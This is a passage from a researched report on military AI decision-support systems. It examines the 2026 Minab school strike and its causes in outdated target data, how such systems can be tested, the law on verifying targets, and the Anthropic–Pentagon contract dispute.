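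NGC2 combines satellite links, private 5G and ground radio for similar reasons. In an earlier jamming test, it rerouted traffic so well that the army had to disable some features to strain it, according to Briefly's *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*. Results were more mixed during a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that hardware overheated and equipment had "semi-frequent connectivity issues" (*‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026). Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The army nevertheless announced at the end of the exercise that NGC2 was "ready to scale", according to U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

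Even with local computers, commanders have to agree beforehand on who may act when nobody can reach the division. The division might allow the brigade to commit its reserve and attack military vehicles on the approach road, since the brigade can observe both for itself. But it should not allow the brigade to strike the fuel depot if only the division receives reports about refugees there. Giving local commanders more freedom whenever a link fails would be dangerous, because an enemy could use jamming to make them fire with less information.

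Units also need to practise working through interference. US Army units prepare a list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency communications, but soldiers have to recognise that a link is failing before they move to the next one. At the Ivy Mass exercise, engineers attached a device to vehicles' communications equipment that imitated jamming without disturbing civilian networks. According to *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026), there were hundreds of reports of soldiers overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise. The increase partly reflects how much more interference they faced, but it also means they got far more practice.

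In the desert exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. They could also use a whiteboard during a network failure, provided somebody keeps it up to date while the tablets are working.

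## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, and American targeting data still listed it as part of the base about ten years after a wall had separated the two. As with the fuel depot in the river example, the data had the correct location for the building but the wrong use. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Iranian decoys or jamming played any part.

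### What the US government has acknowledged

Very little of this is official. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The Pentagon told members of Congress that Central Command had appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command. But in a letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026), House Democrats complained that by 8 October the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released any findings.

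President Trump first blamed Iran, but footage of the attack shows a Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran is not known to have. By June he was saying "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that in July he acknowledged that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school could be AI-generated.

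Nearly everything known about how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, in an article republished by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the article. Two people gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account, but they were describing the same inquiry, so their accounts add little independent evidence about the cause.

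Later reports overlap too. The Los Angeles Times published the most detailed account of the database failures, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The DIA gave its comment in the Los Angeles Times account to Bloomberg, which suggests that the newspaper was carrying a Bloomberg article. If so, two of the main sources on Minab are the same report.

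The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. The Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) says that in June senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon did not appear to have published it by early December.

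As of early July, a second review had not started. After a notable strike, the DIA almost always examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the third phase of a battle damage assessment. Three sources told Cohen that analysts finished the first two phases within a week, but nobody ordered the third. They also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran might have learned from them. A US official disputed part of this, told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase, and blamed the later delay on failures that went back years.

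### How many people died

| Source of the figure | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor's final count | 156 | 120 |
| UN-backed fact-finding mission | At least 156 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reported it | 168 | Most |
| House Democrats' letter, October 2026 | 175 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 182 | 168 |

The prosecutor's death toll is the only one with a full breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. He works for a government at war with the United States, but the UN-backed mission gave the same minimum toll, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). The research group Airwars spent months compiling the victims' names and ages. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US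 strike* reports that more than 100 schoolchildren were killed.

CNN's figure of 168 children probably comes from a misunderstanding. In March, UN human rights chief Volker Türk gave 168 as the total for pupils, teachers and other victims, according to his office, OHCHR (2026). The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* also gives 168 as a total, and adds that there has been no final accounting. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore seems to be about how many adults died. Early reports described the victims as mostly girls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls.

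### How the signal got lost

The building had visible signs of having become a school. By about 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and it had its own entrance. Satellite images from as early as 2017 showed playground markings, according to the news digest Newser. The school had put dozens of photographs of its pupils online, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

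An analyst noticed the signal and wrote it down, but as far as anyone has reported, no commander saw the note. The radar warning at Pearl Harbor also did not reach the person making the decision.

The DIA runs the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The DIA is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), but the move is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Minab's record was not unusually old compared with those in earlier campaigns, since some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years out of date.

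According to the New York Times, the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, the entrance and the playground markings had appeared. Even the old image would then have contained clues to how the building was used, and a newer one would have helped only if somebody had checked it for them. Semafor's sources also say that a reviewer who does not compare an image with an earlier one has little reason to notice that a wall is new.

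Once a building is in the target database, analysts may not look at it again until commanders consider a strike, a former senior defence official said in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, an article that Reader Supported News reposted. This makes the final checks before an attack very important.

### Why the last checks failed

CNN reported in July that senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so out of "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relies on the same three CNN sources, describes repeated warnings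 to re-verify the old intelligence.

These warnings reached commanders but, as far as the reports show, they were about the age of the data and did not identify the school. If such a warning applies to half the sites on a list, an officer still has to find out which of them have changed. That takes staff and time, though planners should have had both if, as General Dan Caine said, they had prepared the opening attack for months or years. The analyst's note concerned one building and would have been easy to act on, but nobody in command is known to have seen it.

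His account and CNN's report of a "rush" can both be true if commanders enlarged the list shortly before the war. The investigation should be able to establish when the Minab site was added to the list for the first day. If it had been there for years, haste would be a poor excuse for not checking it.

US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it asked for formal vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its first years, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He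 also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who tracked where civilians were. After a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration then set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, whose teams worked with commanders on target planning and helped draw up no-strike lists. Hegseth cut these teams by 90 percent, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). Staff numbers reportedly fell from more than ten to one at Central Command, and from over thirty to seven at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports all the commands, according to the House Democrats' letter.

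One person cannot check thousands of targets, so the cuts removed a real chance to catch the error. It is harder to show that a full team would have caught it. The school was already miscategorised when the programme was at full strength, and nobody is known to have moved it to a no-strike list then. The teams might have looked more closely once planners proposed striking it, which is when their advice mattered most.

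### Three explanations

Public debate has produced three accounts of AI's part in the strike. In March, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Semafor that people were to blame. The base was a deliberate target that had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time, while the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. In this account, analysts missed the changes or failed to record them, and AI had little to do with it.

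By September, officials familiar with the investigation were giving a different emphasis, telling Bloomberg that it had identified a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg's report should carry more weight than Semafor's on the official findings because its sources knew the results of an inquiry that had barely begun when Semafor published.

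"Heavy reliance on AI" could still mean several things. Planners can use Maven to generate target lists from the database, including with a language model, and to rank the targets by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction. An AI tool may therefore have moved the Minab base up the list without having helped to classify it. Staff may also have assumed that a target on Maven's screen had already been checked. Or reviewers may have had evidence that the building was a school and accepted the software's output anyway, which would be automation bias. Each would need a different remedy, and it is unclear from the public accounts which happened.

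The third explanation, from Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but turned it into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. If so, the Minab strike was an ordinary result of combining old data with fast software, and similar strikes should be expected.

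Striking faster adds errors only if it reduces checking or makes the target list longer. If two in every 1,000 records are wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets will hit two wrong buildings whether it takes one day or ten, unless somebody uses the extra nine days to check. Speed can also affect how much harm an error does. Minab's pupils were in class because the war had only just begun, and the school might well have been empty a week later.

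The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is also good evidence that this kind of mistake does not require AI. US aircraft hit the embassy in May of that year, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a military supply office. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that American databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier.

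The three explanations agree that the record was wrong. They differ over whether the military would have hit the school without Maven, and evidence that the Pentagon probably already has could help to answer that:

- *The history of the target list.* Maven's logs should show whether a person or an AI tool selected the base for the first day, and when.
- *What the reviewers saw and did.* If they spent an hour on the file but had only the old record, the database was the main problem. If they had a current image in front of them and approved the target in seconds, they relied too much on the system. If they knew that the record needed checking but had a deadline that made this impossible, the pace was to blame.
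- *The other targets.* Investigators could check a random sample of the thousands of sites struck. If old records led to wrong strikes about as often in earlier campaigns, Maven probably added little to the error rate, though it may have added to the number of errors.

The database failure is the best-established cause so far, because every detailed account includes it. The commanders' decision to go ahead despite the warnings comes next, though it rests on three unnamed sources. The claim about reliance on AI is credible but too vague to show how much difference the software made. People decide how much to rely on software and how much time to leave for checking it, so Semafor separated the two too sharply when it blamed humans and not AI in its headline.

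### Could AI have caught the error?

AI could probably have identified the school if somebody had used it for that purpose. Software can compare two satellite images and find differences such as a new wall, a new entrance and a marked playground. This is much easier than spotting a camouflaged launcher, since the building does not move and nobody was trying to disguise it. An internet search could also have turned up the school. Targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times suggested automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person.

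Such a check would produce false alarms, but planners would have time to review them for deliberate targets. Suppose a command has 10,000 sites on file, of which 20 have changed to civilian use. A tool that detects 90 percent of these changes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites would produce 18 useful warnings and 499 false ones. At 15 minutes each, an analyst could review all 517 in about 129 hours, or eleven twelve-hour shifts, which is a small amount of work for a campaign planned over months.

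Computer vision was available at the time. According to Semafor, human reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a closer examination by computer vision if they notice an anomaly. This order is unhelpful because the software is better than people at detecting small changes across thousands of images, but it is used only after a person has noticed something. It is unclear whether anyone requested such an examination for Minab.

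A language model limited to the official target database would not have helped, because it would have repeated the outdated entry.

Better detection alone would not have been enough either, because a person had already detected the change in 2019. If software had detected it and stored the finding in the same unconnected tool, the finding would have been just as useless to the commanders.

### What changed in Maven afterwards

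Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the platform after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information, such as material from the internet, and has tightened the procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

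These changes address the right problem. A conflict between the target record and a business listing for a school is now more likely to appear on an attack planner's screen. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published any test of how many wrong records the new tools find or how many false warnings they produce.

The Yeshiva World notes that Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a building as a probable school and an analyst agrees, the analyst can take it off the day's list. But unless somebody also changes the database, the building is still recorded there as a military site, and it can come back on the next list or through another system that uses the same data. The military would then have the correct information elsewhere but not in its authoritative database, as happened after 2019.

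Letting the software rewrite the database by itself would be risky, because it would sometimes be wrong and an enemy could put false listings online to protect a real base. It would be safer for each flag to block strikes on the site until a named analyst had confirmed or corrected the official record. This would slow some attacks, and commanders would have to accept the delay even at the start of a war.

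Accurate records would not prevent every civilian death. On 1 September 2026 an explosion at a wedding in Kuhestak, another Iranian town, killed five people. The House Democrats' letter cites a Washington Post report that US Navy aircraft fired six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. The Pentagon has not accepted responsibility for that strike. If the report is right, the target may have been correctly identified, and the deaths would instead raise questions about the weapon and the decision to use it so close to a home.

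### Legal assessments

Elise Baker, a lawyer at the Atlantic Council, explained in the Daily Herald that a school is a civilian building even when it is next to a base. The legal dispute is therefore more about what the attackers knew and how carefully they checked than about the school's status.

In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for those responsible to be held to account, and prosecuted where appropriate. It noted that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources, seeking advice on the civilian surroundings and confirming that each target was lawful before approving a strike. If the military relied on outdated information at Minab, those safeguards failed. A government that violates the laws of war must also make reparation, which can include compensation and rehabilitation for survivors.

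The most detailed public assessment came in September from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the Associated Press, it concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged incidentally in an attack on the base.

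The mission concluded that the attackers aimed at the school building and failed to establish what it was. It described this failure as "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness", as quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. Some headlines overstated the conclusion as a finding that the United States had deliberately attacked a school.

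The commanders are not known to have seen the analyst's 2019 note, so it suggests negligence by an organisation that lost its own information. If the reports are right that commanders were repeatedly warned their data was out of date, and they bypassed the warnings to save time, the case for recklessness is much stronger.

Even then, lawyers could disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in cases about attacks on civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's internal records.

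Its report is not legally binding, but courts could eventually use the findings. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In their reported responses, neither explained how the school came to be on the target list.

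## How are these systems tested, and what rules limit their use?

After the Minab strike, the Pentagon and Palantir changed Maven to flag doubtful target records. To check whether the changes work, testers could mix wrong records in with several hundred sound ones, then count how many the software flags and how many the analysts correct. Most of what a battle management system does is harder to test.

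### Why testing is hard

A missile design stays much the same for years, so testers can fire a few dozen and apply the results to the rest. Battle management software changes far more often. During one deployment, the 18th Airborne Corps developed 62 software updates in ten months, or about one every five days, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Defense Command and Control* (2025). At that rate, if a full evaluation took four weeks, the unit would install five or six updates before seeing the results. Performance can also change without a software update, for example when it snows or an ally connects a new radar.

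Testers also need to know what each target actually was, which is much harder to establish in a war than on a test range. After a real strike, investigators may be unable to tell from the rubble who was using the building. A force that investigates only the strikes that draw complaints will miss errors in places with no journalists or surviving relatives to report them. A full damage assessment would help, but commanders do not always order one, and did not at Minab.

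A good software test score does not guarantee good decisions. Two headquarters using the same version can make different numbers of mistakes because one gives its reviewers fourteen minutes per target and the other only three. A realistic test therefore needs ordinary staff working at a wartime pace, which costs much more than running a model on stored images.

### What an adequate test would measure

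| What to measure | How testers could measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors in different conditions | Score the detector separately for snow, night, forest, camouflage and each type of sensor |
| Missed objects | Place vehicles at known positions, or search a random sample of the imagery the software left unflagged |
| Reviewers' catch rate | Plant wrong targets in an exercise, then count how many the staff reject and how many sound ones they reject with them |
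| Age of the data | Check a random sample of target records again, and compare the error rate with the time since the last check |
| Performance when links fail | Repeat a scenario with the network cut, slowed and slightly disturbed |

Separate scores matter because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector is tested on images that each contain one vehicle, and it finds 90 percent of the vehicles in 900 clear images but only 30 percent in 100 snowy ones. Its overall hit rate is 84 percent, but a unit fighting in snow would get a hit rate of 30 percent.

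Testers need large samples to detect rare errors. If they examine 300 approved targets and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be 1 percent, because at that rate about one in twenty such samples would contain no errors. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, a 1 percent error rate would mean 130 wrong targets. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers would need to examine about 3,000 targets and find no errors.

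Testing old records takes less work. Suppose a command has 10,000 target files, and analysts recheck 400 of them at random, spending 15 minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. If eight of those records are wrong, the full set probably contains between 100 and 390 wrong ones. The command would then know before a war how far to trust its list, though not which of the unchecked records are wrong.

To keep up with frequent updates, developers could run a short automatic test on every new version and repeat the full exercise every few months, or whenever they replace a major component such as a language model. The short test would not catch every problem. For example, if an update made a record's date harder to see on the screen, reviewers would miss more errors even though the software's scores stayed the same.

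### What auditors have found

GAO's public audits deal mainly with management, and none appears to measure how often Maven is wrong. For its April 2025 report on CJADC2, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the effort, for which the Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion in fiscal 2025. Units did not widely share what they learned from experiments. Overly strict classification kept data separate, and the officials GAO spoke to knew of nobody working on a solution. Some worried that the Pentagon was becoming dependent on a single supplier of AI software.

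The successes officials reported to GAO were gains in volume and efficiency, which don't measure whether targets were correct. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day, and the 18th Airborne Corps reported a 600 percent improvement in "software efficiency".

GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework to guide investment and track progress, share lessons more widely, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with two recommendations and partly agreed with the third. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three as open.

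Another audit, described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting user feedback. Software that changes every week needs these practices even more than a missile does. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. It may not carry out even those it accepted, since GAO has also reported that the Pentagon had yet to fully implement similar recommendations dating back to 2022.

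Testing is also a problem for AI outside weapons. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the main difficulties officials described. GAO (2026), an August audit of the army's new command system, NGC2, recommended a schedule of which units would receive the equipment each year and a preliminary estimate of the system's lifetime cost, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon agreed and said the army had already taken steps.

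During the same period, the Pentagon cut staff at the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46, saying some of its work was redundant. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so testing continued, but fewer independent people now check the plans and results.

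Independent testing matters for Maven because the office that supports it also promotes it. The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is responsible for giving AI tools to the forces "at speed and scale", according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Its staff may test Maven conscientiously, but a finding that the system was not ready would set back their mission.

### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. If in doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, they must presume it is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

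"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The law therefore requires less checking from an air-defence crew with seconds to act than from planners who have had a target on file for months.

Under the law, commanders may rely on staff and software instead of inspecting the raw data behind 1,000 targets themselves, and they are judged on the information reasonably available at the time. But they are responsible for how that information reaches them. In a 2000 review of NATO's 1999 air war, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and must direct the forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

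If that standard applies to a system like Maven, part of the duty to verify comes long before a strike. A commander would need to know roughly how often the software is wrong in the current conditions, how old the target records are and whether the reviewers have time to check them. A commander who had never asked would find it hard to argue that the staff had done everything feasible.

The same committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. This is fair to the leaders, but it shows how many people can contribute to a serious error without any of them being guilty of a crime. Filtering software involves more people, including the developers who trained the model and whoever set its threshold. Commanders have a weaker defence if somebody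 warned them that the data was old, as CNN reported about Minab.

Better software can also make the duty more demanding. When an analyst needed a day to compare old and new images of one building, a commander could plausibly say that nobody had time to check every site. That excuse is much weaker if software can compare thousands of buildings overnight.

### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

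The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before it enters service. The directive also requires realistic testing, including after changes to the system.

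Suppose the brigade's software finds the pontoon column, ranks it first and proposes a missile, and an officer clicks "approve" after ten seconds. Because the officer selected the target, this is not an autonomous attack, and the software does not need the senior review. If the developers removed the approval step, the combined system would probably need that review. But a ten-second approval may add very little judgement, so two systems that depend almost equally on software can face very different rules.

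There are good reasons not to apply the weapons rules to all decision support. A person can still stop the attack, general law and ordinary test policies still apply, and requiring senior officials to review tools as routine as weather maps would be excessive. Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should specify particular systems and uses rather than regulate "AI" as a whole. For example, a rule could cover only software that nominates people or buildings for attack.

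On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks have centred on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Unless the negotiators widen that scope, the text will not cover a system whose user approves each target.

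The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It recommends that decision-support software assist human judgement without replacing it, and that users be able to question the output and compare it with other sources. It has also urged armed forces to make decisions at a human pace. These recommendations address the problems of rushed review, but no armed force has to follow them.

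The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters considered international law better suited to regulating lethal force, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. The Act therefore does not cover Poland's use of Maven for military planning, but it could apply if a police force used the same software to pick out suspects.

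### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Few rules deal specifically with military AI, so disputes over its limits can arise in contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording for every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

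On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said the Pentagon would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

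Anthropic argued that it understood how its models fail. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and said that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. In court, the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle said the military feared "an operational veto" and restrictions in the software that it did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s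 Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) also objects to the uncertainty created when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

They also disagreed about a comment an Anthropic executive had made to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Michael said the comment raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

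The seriousness of the Pentagon's fear depends partly on what testing can reveal. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To update Claude, it must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. The Pentagon has less need to trust the supplier if these tests can reveal hidden restrictions; otherwise, it has the same problem with every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

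The legal position is split because the Pentagon used two laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. A related case in the Ninth Circuit appeals court was still going on in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

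On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. The majority wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was meant for deceptive acts, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

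The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

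Neither outcome would do much to regulate decision support. Anthropic's two restrictions did not prohibit software that recommends targets to a person, and CSIS cites reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. A company can also change its terms, which cover only its own products. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording leaves the limits to the law, which has few specific requirements for this kind of software. Congress could add requirements that, unlike a contract, would apply to every supplier and every defence secretary.

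### Do stricter checks cost a military advantage?

Stricter checks take time, which can let a moving target escape. In the Iran campaign, US forces struck about 105 dynamic targets a day. If an extra ten-minute check had let one in ten escape, about ten a day would have got away, and some of those might have been launchers that could fire again. An air-defence crew waiting for a check could lose its own base in much less than ten minutes.

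Checking deliberate targets again is far less of a burden. About 9,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets were not dynamic. At 15 minutes each, rechecking all of them would take 2,250 hours, which 50 analysts working twelve-hour shifts could complete in about four days. Planners who have months to prepare can do this before the war starts, without delaying any strikes. The school in Minab was on a list of deliberate targets. Rechecking also leaves more weapons for real targets, because fewer are fired at wrong ones.

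Testing also delays fixes. When Maven's models failed to recognise Russian tanks in the snow in 2022, analysts needed a retrained version quickly, and a month of tests would have left them using a model they already knew was bad. A commander could reasonably use a lightly tested model to search for tanks in open country, where a mistake mostly wastes an analyst's time, but require much stronger evidence before using it to nominate buildings in a town as targets.

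Some officers fear that a rival who skips these steps will move faster. That concern is serious in a missile duel, but much less so when the targets are buildings that will still be there next week. Stricter testing need not reveal a detector's weaknesses to an enemy, because the Pentagon could restrict the detailed results to independent testers and members of Congress cleared to see them.
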